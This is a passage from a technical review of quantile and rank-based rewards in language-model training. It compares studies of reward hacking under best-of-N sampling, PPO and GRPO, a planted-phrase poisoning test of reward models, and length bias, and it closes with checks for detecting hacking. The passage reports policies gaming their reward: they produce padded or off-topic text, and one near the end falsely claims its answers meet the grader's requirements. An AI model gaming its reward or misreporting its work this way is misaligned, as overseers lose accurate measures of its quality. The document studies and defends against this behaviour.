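| Balashankar and colleagues, quantile against raw score | Yes | Yes | Larger model, same preference data |
| Fu and colleagues, reshaped against raw score | Yes | No | DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5-nano |
| Choi and colleagues, ranks against standardised scores | Size of updates differs too | No | GPT-5 |
| Amini and colleagues, log-quantile against raw score | Yes | No | Larger model, same family |
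| Matrenok and colleagues, quantile against raw differences | Loss differs too | No | AlpacaEval's judge |

Balashankar and colleagues' comparison, in which the plain quantile did better on dialogue, comes closest, and its main weakness is the judge.

### Best-of-N as a test of ranks

Best-of-N sampling uses only ranks, so any harm it does at large N would carry over to quantile rewards. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this harm by training proxy reward models on preferences from a fixed gold reward model and using the proxies to select responses. As N grew, the gold reward of the selected responses rose and then fell.

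*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The gold reward model was trained on human preferences. The proxies had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with noise in 25% of the labels in some runs. Where hacking occurred, the gold reward again peaked and then declined. Such small proxies make more errors than the reward models developers normally use, so the position of the peak would not carry over to other systems.

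The paper's more useful contribution is a way to find the peak in advance. Let $g(u)$ be the average gold reward of reference responses at proxy quantile $u$. The average gold reward under best-of-N is then

$$G(N)=\int_0^1 g(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

A developer can estimate the gold win rate for every N before training, using a single set of reference responses with gold scores. In the earlier example, where 5% of responses are worthless but rank highest, the gold win rate peaks at N = 4. The estimate is less precise at large N because few sampled responses rank near the top. A thousand gold-scored responses give about as much information as 120 direct draws from best-of-16, or 20 from best-of-100.

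Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that this curve changes direction at most once, whatever the gold reward, but that is not always true. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for proxy quantiles between 0.5 and 0.9 and above 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. Its average under best-of-N rises to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 45 and climbs back to 0.63 at N = 1,000. The theorem holds if $g$ itself changes direction at most once, which is plausible for many reward models, but it is safer to compute the whole curve than to stop at the first peak.

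The same gold-scored responses can help in choosing beta. Khalaf and colleagues study a softer selection rule, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$. With many candidates, this approaches the optimal policy for the plain quantile with a beta of $1/\lambda$. In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they reversed the relation between proxy and gold reward among the top 5% of responses. The best $\lambda$ then gave about 10% more gold reward than best-of-N once N reached roughly 50. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends the method to scores from several models and fits a weight for each on a small gold-scored sample. A weight can be negative if the proxy is negatively related to gold reward.

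*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, a recent robotics paper, measures the damage from ordering errors with an exact gold reward. A policy proposes N short sequences of movements, and a simulator scores them. The gold reward comes from an accurate simulator, and the proxy comes from the same simulator with deliberate errors in its physics or in the predicted positions of objects. Across 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 increased safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% with the accurate simulator and to 47.0% with the faulty ones. Constraint violations fell from 10.3% to 4.5% with the accurate simulator, but only to 9.1% with the faulty ones.

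Selection still helped on average, but the errors removed about half of its benefit in completion and most of its benefit in safety. On some tasks it did harm. When the robot had to hand over a soda, completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. However, the paper highlights such tasks because they showed the effect, and each figure comes from ten attempts. A second measurement is more convincing because it applies different values of N to the same saved decisions. The selection rule accepted only movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe, but it chose an unsafe movement 95 times at N = 5 and 161 times at N = 75.

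### Bounded rewards against raw scores

Fu and colleagues provide the most dramatic evidence for bounded rewards. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts, using a reward model that ordered 70% of test pairs correctly. Their preferred reward, called PAR, compares the response with M reference responses:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y_m)\big).$$

PAR is a smoothed quantile. For each reference sample, the counted quantile gives a response 1 if it matches or beats the sample and 0 if it loses, whereas PAR gives the probability of winning under the Bradley–Terry model. If we multiplied all scores by a very large number, each sigmoid would become 0 or 1 and PAR would equal the counted quantile. Unlike the counted quantile, PAR gives almost equal rewards to two responses with almost equal scores.

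The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates against the starting model after one pass over the training data, using the benchmark's length correction. The starting model's answers had an average length of 899.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Score clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
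| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping failed completely, even though it bounds the reward. Its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling probably rose with the policy's scores. In a separate experiment with fixed ceilings, a lower ceiling raised the win rate. Quantiles measured against a moving reference policy have a similar weakness, because the top of the scale rises with the policy.

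The second-best method, rescaling by the minimum and maximum, is harder to explain because it keeps the reward linear in the score, so it neither discards magnitudes nor flattens out at the top. It does change the strength of the KL penalty. If scores span 20 points, dividing them by 20 has the same effect on the objective as multiplying beta by 20. Fu and colleagues used a beta of only 0.005, at which one point of raw score offsets 200 nats of KL divergence, so the raw-score run had practically no KL penalty. They also found that raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate under the raw score. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is much smaller than the full range, would strengthen the penalty far less, and the run that did this collapsed. A large part of the gap between PAR and the raw score may therefore come from the effective strength of the penalty.

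Longer training also gives some evidence that the shape matters. In a second pass over the data, the win rate declined under minimum–maximum rescaling but not under PAR. Like the log-quantile, the log-sigmoid is bounded above and steep at the bottom, so its poor result is weak evidence against that shape. However, the log-sigmoid version centred scores on the 85th percentile of the reference scores, whereas PAR compares with each reference response in turn, so the shape may not explain the difference.

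The GRPO runs are a fairer test of the reward's shape, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and so cancels any change of scale. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate under the raw score fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the proxy reward rose. Under PAR, the win rate also fell as the proxy reward rose, but it ended near 0.62. On Qwen3-4B, neither reward led to sustained hacking, and the raw score ended with a slightly higher win rate than PAR, 0.84 against 0.81. PAR's benefit was much larger under PPO. Fu and colleagues attribute much of this to PPO's learned baseline, which becomes unstable when rewards are large, so some of the worst PPO failures may reflect broken training more than a policy exploiting its reward model.

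They also acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint. Its advantage is that quality stays high for longer, which leaves more time to stop training. To check the judge, GPT-5-nano, two of them rated 200 responses from a PAR run. They preferred the trained policy 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the judge.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, tested their method on artificially contaminated rewards. An extreme score in a group leaves the other responses with almost identical advantages, so the method limits the credit any one response can receive. It performed better under contamination than GSPO, a relative of GRPO. The result supports the theory that bounded rewards do well against magnitude outliers, but the method also changes how the algorithm weights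 whole responses.

### A planted flaw, a second judge and a comparison at equal reward

Balashankar and colleagues ran an experiment on reward hacking, but it tested reward models instead of trained policies. They added a phrase to the start of every preferred response in the reward model's training data, using "Sure" for helpfulness and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" for harmlessness. In the test set they added it to the worse responses, so a reward model that relied on the phrase would choose wrongly. They report that calibrated reward models, which convert scores to quantiles, remained more accurate than uncalibrated ones, though they plot the accuracies without stating them in the text.

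This result is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, because exact quantiles keep the order of any two responses to the same prompt and so cannot change how often a reward model picks the better one. Ties might explain the difference. With 100 reference samples, two responses with similar scores can get the same estimated quantile, and if a tie counts as half right, accuracy moves towards 50%. For example, a reward model that gets 30% of the pairs right would appear to get 34% right if a random fifth of them became ties. No policy was trained on the flawed rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether quantiles would have reduced hacking.

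In 2024, Amini and colleagues tested whether the gains from training carried over to a second reward model. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model of the same size, and evaluated it with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. They set N to 100 and sampled at four temperatures with three seeds each. By the larger reward model's scores, training on the log-quantile clearly beat PPO on raw scores at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two were comparable at 0.75 and 1. The results were mostly similar on posts from forums outside the training data.

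Best-of-100 sampling itself had the highest win rate at every temperature, so by the larger model's standard, selection by rank was not yet harmful at N = 100. Both reward models belong to the same family and score the same summarisation task, so they probably share some errors. The comparison with PPO is also uneven. The raw-score run used a beta of 0.05, which the paper calls equivalent to N = 100, but beta's effect depends on the units of the raw score. The log-quantiles also came from the fitted curve, so they did not depend on rank alone.

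The GOPO experiments measure more directly how proxy gains translate into quality. Choi and colleagues compared the two policies at equal proxy reward, using the step at which the rank-based policy first reached GRPO's final validation reward. In three settings with different model sizes, GPT-5 preferred the rank-based policy 52% of the time, so the responses were almost equally good. Rank-based training reached that reward sooner, but it hardly changed how much quality the policy gained for a given rise in proxy reward.

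*Pref-GRPO* reports less reward hacking in image generation after replacing scores with win rates inside each group. With scores as rewards, images became unnaturally dark under one reward model and oversaturated under another while the scores kept rising. But the win rates come from a different reward model, which compares two images directly, so the improvement may be due to that model rather than to the switch to win rates.

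### Length bias

Longer answers often score higher without being better, so length is a convenient sign of reward hacking. Matrenok and colleagues examined the best Llama model from each method on the Magpie-Air data. For every response, they measured the length relative to the reference responses for the same prompt. They also measured the implicit reward, which is beta times the log of how much more likely training made the response. If a policy favours longer responses, its implicit reward should rise with relative length.

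DPO and SimPO both showed a length bias, even though SimPO's answers were shorter on average. QRPO showed almost none. Neither did REBEL, which trains on differences between raw scores, so quantiles cannot be the reason. The paper attributes the difference to two things: the reward model, ArmoRM, was specially trained against length bias, and QRPO and REBEL use its scores, while DPO and SimPO use only which of two responses is better. This explanation is plausible but is still a conjecture, and a reward model without that training might give a different result.

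A policy could also lengthen every response equally and still show a flat trend in implicit reward. On AlpacaEval, QRPO's Llama model trained on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of comparisons before the correction for length and 49.8% after it, while the other three methods scored higher after the correction. QRPO's answers in that setting were therefore probably much longer than the other methods'.

### Checks for a training run

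**Proxy quantile against gold win rate.** This check samples responses to held-out prompts every few hundred steps, computes their average quantile, and uses a separate judge to measure how often they beat responses from the original reference policy (the gold win rate). The sign of hacking is a quantile that rises while the gold win rate falls, as happens beyond N = 4 in the example with invented citations. With 500 prompts, the gold win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so a single small drop may be noise. The raw score is also worth logging because it can keep climbing after the quantile reaches its ceiling.

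The gap can open well before that ceiling. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted probability of beating a reference response tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 but was unreliable above that. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests comparing the share of hacked responses overall with the share among responses that the proxy prefers to the starting model's. If the second share is higher, the proxy's gains are concentrated on hacks. For rank-based training, this comparison works best early on. Once the proxy prefers 95% of responses to the starting model's, the second share can be at most about 5% higher than the first in relative terms, so a stricter condition, such as beating all k reference samples, is more informative.

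With N = 8 and k = 16, the share of saturated responses should rise from about 6% to a third. A share of 70% would mean that the policy has moved well past best-of-8 and that the reward no longer distinguishes between most of its responses. If the gold win rate is still rising, more reference samples or a newer reference policy would let the reward distinguish between them again. If saturated responses score worse with the judge than unsaturated ones, the reward is misranking the top responses, and more samples would only fit the policy more closely to that error.

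If the standard deviation of a prompt's raw reference scores is similar to how much a score changes after a harmless edit, such as altered punctuation, the prompt's ranks are mostly noise. The sign of failure is an average quantile that rises as fast on these low-spread prompts as on the rest, while the gold win rate on them stays near 50%. Dropping those prompts, or giving them less weight, should then lower quality only slightly.

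If 6% of the top-ranked responses share a trick, reading a random 50 of them will turn up at least one example 95% of the time. In Fu and colleagues' raw-score runs, hacked responses took three forms: incoherent text full of impressive terms, extremely long text, and fluent text that was on topic but did not answer the question. One user asked for a price comparison between the Caribbean and Las Vegas and got a long description of Caribbean beaches.

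Hacked responses can also look careful. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model graded answers to science questions against a list of requirements, and one policy learned to claim that its answers met them. A search for such claims flagged 75.2% of its responses, compared with 1.7% for a policy with a different starting point. When the same model regraded the flagged responses after being told to give no credit for mere claims, the first policy's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Once a reader has spotted a trick, regrading like this shows how much of the reward depends on it.
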